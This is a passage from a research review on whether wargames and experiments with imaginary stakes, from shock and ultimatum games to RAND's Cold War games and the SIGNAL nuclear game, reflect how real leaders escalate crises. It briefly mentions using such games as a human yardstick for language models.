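Besides lacking real stakes, the written version asked only a single question about a situation that readers had to imagine for themselves. FeldmanHall and colleagues therefore tried three more detailed versions in which the money and shocks were still imaginary. The first was a longer written description. In the second, people worked through all 20 rounds on a computer. In the third, they also met the other person and felt the sample shock. People kept more money with each step toward realism, and in the third version they kept about as much as people did when the stakes were real.

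The most realistic imaginary version came closest to changing only the stakes, although it left out the video, and its hypothetical bias was close to zero. Most of the gap between £12.52 and £1.53 therefore seems to come from the written scenario's lack of detail rather than the absence of real consequences. The evidence is slim because the comparison had only 15 people in one group and 20 in the other. If both groups varied as much as the people playing for real did, the comparison could easily have missed a true difference of £3. The mouse experiment had no realistic imaginary version, so its 18-point difference could also come from a lack of detail in the scenario.

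This is the best experimental argument for elaborate wargames. A game with roles, teammates, maps and several turns is closer to the most realistic shock game than to a paragraph on a questionnaire, so its players may behave more like people with something at stake. This also complicates comparisons with language models, which usually receive the crisis as text. Some of the difference between the experts and the models in the Taiwan game may come from how vividly the crisis was presented to each.

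In both experiments, people were more willing to cause harm when the consequences seemed real. But hurting one mouse spared five others, while in the shock game causing harm only earned the participant money. A crisis can involve either motive. An order to fire on attackers to save a ship's crew is closer to the mouse dilemma, and a risky war that keeps a leader in office is closer to the shock game.

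It is also unclear why more students pressed the button. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of a leading theory of moral judgment, objects to assuming that people who choose to act are weighing consequences and people who choose to do nothing are following moral rules. Students at the cages may have wanted to spare as many mice as possible, or they may have felt an urge to act while a clock ran down. For a leader who could start a war by acting, concern for the number of victims would favor holding fire, whereas an urge to act would favor shooting.

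### Ultimatum games with very large sums

In bargaining experiments, unlike those involving mice or a stranger in another room, the other side can respond, and both sides can lose by failing to agree. The ultimatum game, which Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze first studied in 1982, reduces bargaining to one offer. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing.

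In American experiments with $10 or $15, proposers often offer as much as 40 percent, and responders frequently refuse small offers, giving up money to avoid being treated unfairly. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so the proposer could keep nearly everything.

Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, tested whether people would still refuse unfair offers when refusal was very expensive. They ran the game in Indian villages, with the largest sum 1,000 times the smallest, and designed it to encourage low offers so that responders would have unfair ones to refuse. According to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a summary of the experiment, the largest sum was about a year's income and the next largest about a month's. Responders refused more than a quarter of offers when a month's income was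 at stake, but only one in 24 when a year's income was. As the sum grew, proposers offered more money but a smaller share.

One refusal in 24 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20 percent, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, Andersen and colleagues found overall that responders were less likely to refuse the same share of a larger sum. It took a lot of money to lower refusals, and many people still chose nothing over an unfair offer when a month's income was at stake.

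A theory that Matthew Rabin published in 1993 could explain this. As Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2017), in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, describe it, people value both money and the chance to repay unfairness, but the second value has a ceiling. In a simplified version, a responder receives an offer of a share s of a sum M. Refusing costs sM. If the satisfaction of refusing is worth at most F, the responder refuses only when

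sM < F.

Suppose a responder would give up at most $50 to reject an unfair offer. If offered 10 percent, the responder would turn down $10 out of $100 but accept $1,000 out of $10,000, although both offers are equally unfair.

Larger sums have less predictable effects on proposers. Some may offer a larger share because they are more afraid of losing everything, while others may offer a smaller one because they realize the responder will find the money hard to refuse. Karagözoğlu and Urhan suggest that opposing effects like these may partly explain why the bargaining experiments they reviewed have no clear common result. Some found effects when the stakes rose by a few dollars, and others found none when they rose from $200 to $20,000. In *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers*, a meta-analysis of 31 of these studies, Larney, Rotella and Barclay report that many had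 too few participants to detect an effect.

The Indian results might suggest that leaders would accept bad terms that wargame players reject, and so that players are too ready to escalate, but only if F has a ceiling. A responder in an ultimatum game never meets the proposer again, but a government that gives in to a threat may face further demands, lose office or alarm its allies. If the harm from giving in grows as fast as the harm from war, raising the stakes may not make refusal rarer.

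### A prisoner's dilemma on television

In the ultimatum game, the responder knows the offer before answering, but governments in a crisis often have to act without knowing what the other side will do. Contestants in the final round of the British game show *Golden Balls* faced the same uncertainty, and they played for far more money than most laboratories can afford. Two contestants could first talk and promise whatever they liked, then each secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, each took half. If only one stole, that contestant took everything. If both stole, neither got anything.

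The game is a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. *Split or Steal?* (Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) analyzed the 574 decisions in 287 episodes. The jackpots averaged £13,416, with a median of £4,300 and a maximum of £100,150. Because their size depended largely on random draws, the researchers could separate the effect of the money from the contestants' character better than in shows where skilled players build up the prize.

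Contestants chose to split 53 percent of the time. The rate was 73 percent for jackpots of up to £500, fell to about 45 percent as the sums grew, and stayed roughly level above £1,500. In a quarter of the episodes, both contestants stole and lost the whole jackpot.

Contestants seem to have treated a few hundred pounds, a large sum in a laboratory experiment, as too little to be worth looking greedy on television. Van den Assem and colleagues call such sums "big peanuts". Contestants appeared to judge the jackpot partly by comparing it with what it could have been. In the early episodes, doubling the largest possible jackpot raised cooperation by more than 12 percentage points when the actual jackpot was the same. The effect faded in later episodes, perhaps because contestants had watched the show and knew what an ordinary jackpot was.

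Thierry Post and colleagues found something similar with another show, *Deal or No Deal*, and classroom copies of it. Students took similar risks whether the average prize was €40 or €400, and their choices resembled those of television contestants playing for an average prize of about €400,000. Within each version, however, people became more cautious as the amounts rose.

If people judge stakes by comparison with other outcomes in the same game, wargame players might take an imaginary sinking seriously because it is a large loss by the standards of the scenario. But players who know that the scenario could end in nuclear war might dismiss the loss of a destroyer as minor, while a president who was not expecting a crisis would not.

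Contestants who explicitly promised to split were 31 percentage points more likely to do so, and a promise was the best available clue to what someone would do. Yet contestants who heard a promise were no more likely to split than those who did not. Contestants were also about 21 points less likely to split if their opponent had earlier voted to remove them from the show. They ignored a useful signal and held grudges even with thousands of pounds at stake, so a wargame team that dismisses a sincere assurance from the other side is not necessarily doing so because the stakes are imaginary.

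A contestant who expected the other to steal lost nothing by stealing too, because the result was zero either way. This is an important difference from a nuclear crisis, where answering an attack with an attack may be far worse than giving way. A larger jackpot made betrayal more tempting, but the only penalty for mutual betrayal was still the lost prize. The contestants also chose in front of a television audience, which may have encouraged them to appear kind or, just as plausibly, to avoid appearing gullible.

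In *Standing united or falling divided?*, Van Dolder, van den Assem and colleagues studied a third show, in which groups of three contestants had to agree on who would get each of three unequal shares of a large sum. Contestants who announced that they would not back down did well relative to the others, but they did not take home more money in absolute terms, and they left the others worse off.

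### Laboratory games about war

Some experimenters have modeled war directly, starting from the puzzle of why states fight at all. Fighting wastes lives and money, so both sides should prefer an agreement that reflects the war's likely result. Political scientists offer two main reasons why states may fight anyway. One is private information, since each side knows its own strength and has reason to exaggerate it. The other is the commitment problem, which arises when one side is growing stronger and cannot make a binding promise not to use its strength later.

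An invented example shows how the commitment problem works. Two sides divide $10 today and another $10 tomorrow. If they fight a war today, the winner takes all $20, and the war costs each side $2. Side A has an 80 percent chance of winning a war today but would have only a 20 percent chance tomorrow.

- If A fights today, it can expect 0.8 × $20 − $2 = $14.
- If A waits, fighting tomorrow would be worth 0.2 × $10 − $2 = $0, so B will have no reason to offer it anything then. Even if B hands over all of today's $10, peace is worth only $10 to A.

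So A attacks, and B can expect 0.2 × $20 − $2 = $2. Both would be better off if B gave A all of today's money and half of tomorrow's, which would leave A with $15 and B with $5. But once tomorrow comes, B has no reason to hand over the half it promised.

Quek (2017), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, tested both explanations in the laboratory. Participants played a bargaining game on computers for about an hour and were paid in cash at the end for the money they secured, by agreement or by force. Fighting had a cost. The commitment problem made conflict much more frequent. Private information made no significant difference when power was shifting between the players. Quek also wrote a thesis that compares such experiments with the wars between China and Japan, which helps check whether the same mechanism operates outside the laboratory.

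Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) studied the same problem and found that high fighting costs almost eliminated these wars, provided that the rising side made a large enough offer at the start. This also happens in the invented example. If fighting costs $7 instead of $2, attacking today is worth only $9 to A, so A would accept an offer of all of today's $10 but would still attack if offered only $8.

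These games leave out flags, armies and public opinion. Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues kept more of a crisis's setting and studied the decision-makers. In a 2006 experiment, 200 volunteers each led a fictional country in a computer wargame. Overconfident players were more likely to go to war and did worse when they fought, according to a New Scientist article that Daily Kos reposted. The Decision Lab's *Overconfidence* reports that men in particular overestimated their chances. In *Dead Certain* (2012), Johnson, McDermott and colleagues found that confidence and political conservatism both predicted aggression in a simulated international crisis. They suggest that such tendencies may have served people well in ancestral conflicts but may be harmful now that leaders command mass armies from a distance.

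These are correlations between players' traits and their conduct, so they do not show that making someone more confident would make them more aggressive. They do show that the escalation rate depends on who plays. A human yardstick based on confident volunteers could be higher than one based on diffident volunteers, even in an otherwise identical game.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that overconfidence was also widespread among some 2,000 national security officials, although two minutes of training reduced it significantly. This gives some reason to think that the link between overconfidence and aggression could matter in government too, but the finding concerns officials' judgments of uncertainty, not their decisions to use force. Johnson and colleagues were cautious about this in their earlier work, saying that behavior in wargames needs study "whether or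 not they also reflect real war," as quoted by The Decision Lab.

None of these conflict experiments compared real with hypothetical payoffs. Quek's participants played for cash, but no comparison group played the same game for imaginary money. The experiments can therefore show how shifting power or the cost of fighting affects people in a particular game, but not whether payment changes how often they fight or how strongly they respond to these factors.

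A laboratory could easily fill this gap by applying Fitzgerald's design to Quek's game, randomly varying both the commitment problem and whether the money is real. The result would still concern small sums, but researchers who use unpaid games to study conflict do not yet have even that evidence.

### A prize for winning and a penalty for catastrophe

Whether paying wargame players makes them behave more like leaders depends on what the payment rewards. Researchers can rarely impose a serious loss on players, so the simplest incentive is a bonus for the winner. With that incentive, a player who starts a ruinous war loses only the chance of a bonus.

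Suppose an attack would bring victory with probability q and catastrophe otherwise, while negotiation would bring victory with a smaller probability h and a harmless stalemate otherwise. A player who receives a bonus only for victory should attack whenever q is greater than h. A leader who values victory at V and suffers a loss L in a catastrophe should attack only if

qV − (1 − q)L > hV,

or L < V(q − h)/(1 − q). If q is 50 percent and h is 30 percent, the bonus makes attack the better choice for the player. The leader should attack only if the catastrophe is less than 0.4 times as bad as victory is good. No nuclear war would meet that condition, yet the player with the bonus would attack every time. Making the bonus larger would not help, because the amount drops out of the player's calculation.

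A winner's bonus may therefore raise aggression, even though it makes the stakes more real. None of the experiments above tested this directly, but there is evidence that payment terms affect how hard people compete. Chowdhury and coauthors modeled conflict as a laboratory contest in which participants bid for a prize from a limited budget. Participants who also received a fixed payment, whether they won or lost, bid less than those with the same budget and no fixed payment. The researchers attribute this to a wealth effect, in which people who already have some money secured compete less hard for more. A participation fee could therefore also change the escalation rate in a paid wargame.

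A better design would give players money at the start and take it away from both sides if the war got out of control. Quek's game partly does this, because fighting destroys value, and the results of Abbink and colleagues suggest that people respond when the cost is high enough. But the players would still be losing only their own money, which they had received an hour earlier. To come closer to a leader's position, they would have to risk something that belonged to other people, as participants in the shock game believed they were doing.

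We can't assume that a paid wargame is a better yardstick for language models than an unpaid one until researchers have tried this. A bonus for victory could raise the human escalation rate and make an aggressive model look restrained.

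## What wargame designers, critics and players say about play without consequences

Nobody has run the same crisis game with and without real consequences, so most claims about how their absence changes play come from people who run, study or play wargames. These people have seen far more crisis play than any economist, but they disagree about the direction in which it differs from behavior in a real crisis, and they usually argue from experience rather than quantitative data.

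### Arguments that players escalate too readily

The most direct statement comes from Rubel (2006), a retired naval aviator who headed the wargaming department at the U.S. Naval War College at the time. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* says players tend to be more aggressive than they would be with real lives at stake, for three reasons: nobody dies in a game; senior players do not hear from the commanders whose units they endanger, who would protest furiously in a real war; and the game has a known end, so players do not need to plan for what comes after.

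Rubel's example comes from Cold War games, in which players on the American side often lost groups of amphibious ships because they had left them in exposed positions. This is good evidence that people are careless with imaginary forces, but a player who forgets to protect a ship may have no wish to widen the war. The argument about the day after applies more directly to escalation, and researchers can check it. If it is right, escalation should cluster in the last turn, when the other side can no longer reply.

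Players may also escalate because they want to find out what happens. Perla and McGrady note that, because "it's only a game", games permit behavior that would not occur in reality. They also draw on the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who valued games because people can make mistakes in them and discuss those mistakes afterwards. A player who shares that view has a good reason to try a dangerous order in a game.

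The control team can also push a crisis onward. In 2000, the Naval War College's annual Global War Game put its American players on the brink of war, where only very fast decisions could prevent catastrophic casualties. A small cell of experts on the control team made the decisions that would normally fall to a president. Rubel, who watched the game, reports that pressure from its directors made this cell decide quickly and aggressively, which let the military players strike first and win a smashing victory. The official assessment praised the fast, networked command behind the victory. Rubel thought the political side was too unrealistic for the game to support that conclusion.

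This bias came from the directors, so a stronger sense of the stakes would not have removed it. Rubel adds that military games often have a thin or unrealistic political setting so that the fighting their sponsors want to study can take place. A high escalation rate in such a game therefore partly reflects what the sponsor wanted to study.

### Arguments that players hold back too much

A wargame puts no lives at risk, but it can affect the players' careers. Perla and McGrady point out that players still try to manage how colleagues see them, and often represent their organizations as well. An officer whose superior is in the room may not want to be remembered as the player who started a nuclear war.

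Reputation can also encourage boldness. Rubel describes players who "fight the scenario", objecting to its details so that they have an excuse if they lose. People who worry that much about losing may prefer a risky attack to a humiliating retreat. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), a report by a working group of experienced wargamers, lists career pressure among the conditions that can lead to deceptive games, but does not suggest that it always favors caution. Players have a real reputation to lose, and how they protect it depends on what their colleagues admire.

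A second argument that wargames produce too little escalation is that they lack the fear, anger and exhaustion of a real crisis. Rubel quotes Admiral Arleigh Burke: "Nobody can actually duplicate the strain that a commander is under". Emery (2021), in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, recalls a related criticism by Carol Cohn, who spent time among American nuclear strategists in the 1980s. Cohn objected that their models of limited nuclear war assumed calm, well-informed leaders who never felt despair or pressure from the public.

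Survey evidence suggests how such pressure might work. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which people who opposed nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the projected number of American troop deaths rose. The researchers attribute support for nuclear strikes partly to gut feeling and to psychic numbing, the tendency to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. These effects were stronger in people with punitive attitudes. News of actual deaths might shift opinion further than projections do, in which case players in a seminar room would escalate less than leaders. But the survey respondents had nothing at stake either, so their answers may exaggerate or understate what a president would feel.

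The effect of leaving domestic politics out of a game is equally ambiguous, because doing so removes both voters who demand revenge and voters who fear a war.

### What kind of knowledge a wargame yields

None of these arguments is quantified, and Rubel doubts that wargames can readily provide the numbers. Engineers can be very confident in their calculations for a bridge, and pollsters can state a margin of error, but people do not understand the main elements of war well enough to put odds on them. Rubel therefore calls the knowledge from a game "indicative". A game can reveal possibilities and likely links between causes and effects, but people must still judge whether those links would hold in a real war.

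Rubel is particularly wary of counting results across games. One military organization pooled the results of many games and gave more weight to those that recurred. But the same senior experts often attended many of the games, so the count partly measured how often they repeated their opinions. Similar events can also have different causes. Rubel imagines two games in which several ships of one type sink. In one, the ships sink because the game tests their defenses. In the other, the umpires sink them to see how headquarters handles the reports. Adding the losses together would not show how vulnerable the ships are.

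An escalation rate is a count of this kind. If four of ten teams open fire, their discussions may show that they feared for a ship's crew or misread a Chinese signal, and a real government might make the same mistake. But by Rubel's standard, the 40 percent rate would not be a valid estimate of how often governments open fire.

Rubel makes an exception for simple games that researchers run many times to study communication within a command staff, because the players really do communicate. The same reasoning supports comparing language models with people in one fixed game, since both really choose from the same list of orders.

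In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), also writing from the Naval War College, likewise deny that wargames predict outcomes. They argue that a game's value lies in what people do when something unexpected happens, such as the loss of an aircraft carrier. That defense still assumes that players respond to an imaginary loss somewhat as they would to a real one.

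### How a game's story makes players feel responsible

Perla and McGrady give a reason to think they do. Readers of a novel briefly believe what they read, then discount it as fiction, and they try less hard to discount it when they don't need to act on it. Players do have to act. The designers present the beginning of a story, and the players construct the rest through their orders and conversations. They suspend disbelief once when they take on a role and again when they use that role to continue the story. When a move goes wrong, their own decision has failed, and Perla and McGrady argue that this leads players to accept responsibility and feel some of what a real official would feel.

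Perla and McGrady's experimental evidence is modest. In one experiment, students who had read a suspenseful account of George Washington's election took longer to confirm that he was the first president than students who had read a plain one. Perla and McGrady concede that this "doesn't prove much". The experiment measured how quickly students answered a factual question, and nobody had to make a decision.

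The smallpox game Dark Winter illustrates both the power and the danger of a good story. In June 2001, former governors and senior officials spent two days responding to an imaginary outbreak, with former senator Sam Nunn playing the president. Nunn later told Congress about the players' "simulated shock, stress, and horror". Their distress was genuine, but much of it came from the designers' assumption that each infected person would infect ten others, which Perla and McGrady consider far too many.

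Feeling responsible does not necessarily make players cautious, because a player who feels responsible for a ship's crew may fire to protect them. Emery goes further than Perla and McGrady, arguing that a realistic game restrains players from using nuclear weapons.

### Two Cold War games at RAND

Emery's evidence comes from two games that rival divisions at RAND built in the mid-1950s. Both divisions called their creation the Cold War Game.

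RAND's mathematicians wanted a game that could test strategies scientifically, so they tried to confine human judgment to writing the rules. Over two weeks, a few players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with an economy of five commodities. They could trade, form alliances, sabotage one another and fight conventional or atomic wars, and they could see one another's boards. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, compared a player to "an analogue computer" that receives signals from an artificial environment and produces decisions. A table fixed the percentages of capital, population and military strength lost in each hydrogen bomb attack.

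The players used nuclear weapons several times. In one game, the United States and the Soviet Union used hydrogen bombs among their first moves, and the third player, an invented Middle Eastern power, then occupied both countries. The final round began in the present, covered about two years and ended when atomic war broke out.

RAND's social scientists thought this design ridiculous and made their own. Emery credits Herbert Goldhamer, Hans Speier and their colleagues with this early form of the free-form crisis game, which Jones traces to Schelling. They played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two lasted a few days each and served mainly to work out the rules. The third took four weeks, with a dozen staff members working on it half time. The fourth occupied thirteen people, including three senior American diplomats, almost full time for a month.

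In that last round, specialists played the governments of the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. They submitted written moves to referees, who could leak part of a move, or false information about it, to the other side. A "Committee on Nature" added events that no government controls, such as famines, inventions and the deaths of important people. The French government was so unstable in the game that it exasperated the American team, much as the real one did. At one point, the Soviet team modernized its forces while pursuing a peaceful foreign policy. The NATO players began to doubt their plans for defending Europe and became more aware of how many people an atomic war there would kill.

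Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the game's four rounds. W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, reported in 1958 that players had felt "a sense of crushing responsibility" and sometimes found the game exhausting. Some had called for "bold, imaginative policies" in print or in the classroom and had criticized Western leaders as timid, but in the game they usually behaved as cautiously as those leaders. Davison later ran a version at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A graduate student who was a committed Democrat played the United States and said afterwards that he finally sympathized with John Foster Dulles, the Republican secretary of state.

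Emery attributes the difference between the two games to realism. The social scientists' game engaged players' emotions, which evoked a moral reluctance that the players rarely put into words. The mathematicians' game reduced deaths to percentages and did not evoke that reluctance. Emery also argues that fear of retaliation cannot be the whole explanation, because it should have restrained the players in both games.

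### Whether realism caused the restraint

Emery calls the comparison a strong test because both games took place at one institution at about the same time. But the games differed in almost every other way, and several of those differences could have produced the same result even if emotion had no effect.

The rules of the mathematicians' game seem to have rewarded striking first. For at least one type of attack, a country that had not yet been hit that year destroyed 50 percent of a fresh target's capital and 30 percent of its population. A country striking back after a hit destroyed only 30 and 15 percent. If several attacks hit a country in one year, only the largest losses counted. A player who attacked first could therefore gain a large advantage and knew that the damage from the reply was capped. Fear of retaliation should restrain players less under such rules, which weakens Emery's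 argument that this fear would have restrained players equally in both games.

The social scientists gave their players different instructions. Most teams had to act as they thought their governments would. Since the American and Soviet governments were not fighting a nuclear war in 1955, a team could stay below the nuclear threshold simply by imitating its government well. The American team, however, could choose whatever strategy it thought best and largely ignore domestic politics. It also held back, but the Soviet team avoided dramatic provocations and so gave it little reason to escalate.

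The referees also judged whether each move was feasible and recorded only those that were. They might have rejected a sudden nuclear attack, although Emery does not report that they ever did. The mathematicians' game included only one political scientist, whereas the other game drew on regional experts and diplomats, who might have been cautious under any rules.

Finally, there were very few games. If each of the social scientists' four rounds had an even chance of going nuclear, there would be a one in sixteen chance that none of them did. For the two long rounds alone, the chance would be one in four. Emery acknowledges that it is not certain why the mathematicians' players crossed the nuclear threshold so easily, and says they may have lacked commitment to the game or wanted to test its limits.

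Davison's observation is more persuasive than the contrast between the games, because it compares the same people's writing and play. The stakes were imaginary in both, so something other than real consequences made them more careful when they played. One rule should even have encouraged experiments, since the referees could return to an earlier moment and replay it with a different move. But Davison gave no figures and supported the method. The change of task might also account for some of the caution, since writers argue for what a government should do, while most of the players had to predict what it would do.

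Later games at MIT followed the social scientists' model. Emery reports that the political scientist Reid Pauly examined 26 of them, played between 1958 and 1972, and found nuclear use in only two. Of 77 participants who described their experience, 65 percent reported "extreme" or "intense" emotional involvement. These figures cannot show that involvement caused the restraint, because there was no comparison group that felt less involved. In the two games with nuclear use, American troops faced serious defeat, so players' vivid sense of what their side might lose may have encouraged escalation.

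The MIT players seldom made moral arguments. They talked about deterrence, practicality and what other governments or the public would think of them. Emery replies that defense professionals had learned to keep moral concerns out of their discussions, so the players' silence does not prove that they had no such concerns. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test with transcripts, since both moral talk and its absence would fit the theory.

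Realism may well have contributed to the restraint at RAND, but we cannot separate its effect from those of the rules, the players and the instructions using the records. The games also show how much a human yardstick can vary, since a language model that used nuclear weapons in a quarter of its games would seem restrained compared with RAND's mathematicians but reckless compared with its social scientists.

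### Experimental wargames with hundreds of players

Separating these causes requires many games that differ in only one respect. In a 2018 *Science* article, *Next-generation wargames*, Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues argued that cheap game software and cloud computing had made this possible. Traditional wargames are almost all different, and Reddie told AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, that researchers cannot combine a game about Vietnam with one about Korea and draw a meaningful conclusion.

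The team built an online game called SIGNAL, in which three players run invented countries named Green, Purple and Orange on a map of hexagons. For five rounds, they build towns and bases, collect resources and try not to lose territory, and the highest score wins. Only Green and Purple have nuclear weapons. Each round begins with a signaling phase, in which players place tokens on the map and lay action cards face down. The backs of the cards show whether an action is nuclear, so players can threaten or bluff before they act. Fixed rules decide every outcome, so no control team pushes the crisis along.

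In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used SIGNAL to study whether smaller nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. In 209 games, Green and Purple had only high-yield weapons, which destroy six hexagons. In another 216, they also had a low-yield weapon, which destroys one hexagon, and an electromagnetic pulse weapon, which disables infrastructure. Some players came from a Berkeley laboratory and some from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

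For comparison, 208 people took a survey that described similar situations. They advised a leader about a rival's new military base, an anonymous cyberattack and a nuclear threat, again either with or without the smaller weapons. The percentages below follow from Reddie and Goldblum's regression estimates.

| Outcome | High-yield weapons only | Smaller weapons too |
|---|---|---|
| Games with any nuclear use | 73% | 73% |
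| Games with nuclear use before the last round | 61% | 66% |
| Survey respondents who recommended nuclear use | 33% | 64% |
| Survey respondents who ranked it as their first choice | 9% | 15% |

The smaller weapons nearly doubled the share of survey respondents who recommended nuclear use but made almost no difference in the SIGNAL games. The gap between the two effects is about 3.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Fitzgerald warns about this kind of error, in which the way researchers collect decisions changes a treatment effect. Researchers who relied only on the survey would have concluded that small nuclear weapons are dangerously tempting, but they would have found little reason to worry if they had relied only on SIGNAL.

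Either greater involvement in the game or the survey's format may explain the contrast. Survey respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, so a longer list of nuclear options gave them more chances to include one. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only first choices, the effect of the smaller weapons was half as large in their model and no longer statistically significant. They also did not randomly assign people to the game or the survey, and both sets of decisions were hypothetical.

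The rates of nuclear use are even harder to compare. Nuclear use occurred in 73 percent of games and 33 percent of survey answers. This doesn't necessarily mean that play makes people more than twice as aggressive, because a game counts if either of its two nuclear-armed players uses a nuclear weapon at any point. About 36 percent of those players were the first in their game to do so, which is close to the survey figure, though others then used nuclear weapons in reply.

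SIGNAL also allows a test of Rubel's argument that players escalate because nothing comes after the game. The estimates imply that 156 games reached the last round without nuclear use, and that players used nuclear weapons in that round in 41 of them, or 26 percent. If the risk was the same in every earlier round, it was about 22 percent per round. So nuclear use did not rise much in the last round, when nobody could retaliate. The test is limited because players knew from the start when the game would end and could lose only points, whereas a leader would have to live in the country that remained.

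SIGNAL shares much with the RAND mathematicians' game, including invented economies, fixed rules and frequent nuclear war. This fits Emery's view that abstraction makes nuclear use easier, but it fits equally well with the idea that players use whatever weapons help their score. Compton and colleagues warn that when an algorithm decides the results, players may stop thinking about strategy and try to "beat the machine".

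### The dispute over who should play

Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues (2019) objected to the team's approach in *Applying wargames to real-world policies*, which *Science* published with a response. They questioned whether players who are not senior policymakers can tell governments much about national security. Many wargamers share this concern. Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend players who share the beliefs and preferences of the people they represent, and "ideally the decision makers themselves".

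Reddie and Goldblum answered with data in their later article, citing work by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer that found little difference between how elites and the public behave. In SIGNAL, education, self-reported knowledge of nuclear issues and experience of national security work made little difference to whether a game went nuclear. Players who reported such knowledge were somewhat less likely to use nuclear weapons first, but the evidence for this was weak. Games with more players from national security jobs were more likely to involve high-yield weapons.

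This reply only partly answers the objection. Working in national security is different from being president, and Pauly found that elite players in the MIT games were more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than others. The objection is most serious if someone uses SIGNAL's 73 percent to estimate what leaders would do, which Reddie and Goldblum do not. It matters less for estimating the effect of adding a new weapon if leaders and ordinary players respond to that weapon in similar ways, but nobody has tested this with actual leaders.

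Recruiting better players would also take away the method's main advantage, which is the number of games it can produce. Senior officials will not play 425 games, and a month-long exercise like RAND's could not be repeated that many times. Reddie told the Lawfare podcast that designers have to balance analytical usefulness against realism.

### How to measure felt stakes

Stakes that players only feel can probably stand in for real ones to some extent. In FeldmanHall and colleagues' shock experiment, people playing a detailed imaginary version kept about as much money as people who believed the shocks were real, and Davison saw people who wrote boldly become cautious when they played. But what players feel depends on what the game makes vivid. Thinking about millions of dead Europeans may restrain them, while seeing their own army collapse may make them less restrained.

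Researchers could measure the substitution directly if they ran one conflict game in three versions with randomly assigned players. Let B be the escalation rate in a bare written version with imaginary payoffs, I the rate in an immersive version with the same imaginary payoffs, and R the rate when the payoffs are real. The share of the hypothetical bias that immersion removes is then

s = (I − B) / (R − B).

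A value of 1 means immersion fully replaces real stakes, and 0 means it has no effect. A negative value means it moves players in the wrong direction. If 50 percent of players escalate in the bare version, 40 percent in the immersive one and 30 percent with real payoffs, s is one half. The measure is unreliable if B and R are almost equal, because there is little bias to remove.

Quek's bargaining game about war would suit this design because its payoffs can be real money. The players should also report how involved they felt, as the MIT participants did, so that researchers can check whether the immersive version worked. Researchers could also run two immersive versions, one focused on the victims of an attack and the other on the danger to the player's own side. Both should reduce escalation if Emery is right that emotional realism itself produces restraint, but they should have opposite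 effects if players react to whatever the story emphasizes.

Such a study would need far more games than RAND or MIT ever played. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the escalation rate from 40 to 20 percent, researchers would need about 80 games of each version. SIGNAL shows that this is feasible online, and Reddie and Goldblum mention a planned comparison of its online, board game, tabletop and survey forms. For nuclear war, such a comparison can measure I − B, the change that immersion produces, but not R, so researchers still wouldn't know whether immersion had brought players closer to how a leader would behave.

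## Wargames set beside real crises

Laboratory experiments can't measure how often real leaders escalate, so that evidence has to come from the record of actual crises. During the Cold War, several people who ran wargames compared their players' behavior with that of governments, and some of their games took place while the real crisis was still going on. These comparisons are the most direct evidence on the gap between players and leaders, but there are very few of them.

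### Three European crises at RAND

Averch and Lavin (1964) made the most explicit comparison between wargames and real crises in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*. They describe three RAND games, each set in an invented European confrontation between 1966 and 1969. A blue team played the United States, a red team played the Soviet Union, and both could escalate as far as general war. William Jones, who later wrote *On Free-Form Gaming*, designed the procedures and revised them after each game to correct faults.

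The first game, set in northern Europe, took two afternoons. Teams of five had about an hour to agree on their plans and then revealed them to each other in a joint seminar, which ended any secrecy. The second, set in central Europe, ran for five mornings and kept the teams apart. The third, set in southern Europe, lasted two weeks, and the teams met on alternate mornings so each could respond to the other's latest move. Its blue team had a president and a secretary of state, who outranked a separate pair playing the secretary of defense and the chief of staff. In all three games, American forces were weaker than Soviet forces in the area of the crisis.

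The blue players argued most about how to escalate. Some favored "continuous" escalation, in which a country does only slightly more than it is already doing. This tests the other side's intentions at a low level of violence and gives it more chances to back down. Others objected that an opponent with stronger local forces can predict small steps and match them. They wanted "quantum" escalation, in jumps so large that the red team could not calculate the risk of continuing.

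The blue teams began with small steps, which the red teams usually matched. After a few such exchanges, the blue players decided that small steps were useless and took much larger ones without further testing the red team's intentions. Averch and Lavin thought this often produced too little pressure early in the crisis and too much later.

They thought tit-for-tat replies were more common in the games than in history. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the Soviet Union could have answered American pressure over its missiles in Cuba by putting pressure on West Berlin, but it didn't. They also knew of no real crisis in which the Soviet Union had persisted as long as their red teams did.

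Averch and Lavin attributed part of the escalation to the design of the games. Real governments have many ways to talk, including informal agents whom they can later disown and private meetings between ambassadors. In the games, every message went through the control team, and a diplomatic note without a military move tended to look like weakness. A real crisis might therefore escalate much more slowly. But they considered it "moot" whether leaders would stop at a lower level than the players had, because both superpowers had so much at stake in Europe.

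The control team also prolonged at least one crisis. In the southern game, the red team heard that an important smaller country was wavering in its loyalty and told the control team it was willing to accept the blue team's terms. The control team then changed that country's behavior so the game could continue. Anyone counting escalation in this game would have to decide whether to include moves made after one side had tried to settle.

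Averch and Lavin warned that no game can reproduce the emotional environment of a real crisis. They added that nobody in a game obstructs a president's orders as real bureaucracies do, and that game designers cannot imitate real surprise. They therefore used games to generate hypotheses but distrusted conclusions drawn from them. Their own comparison deserves similar caution because it is an informed judgment about three games, with no count of moves and no systematic sample of real crises.

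### The Berlin games of September 1961
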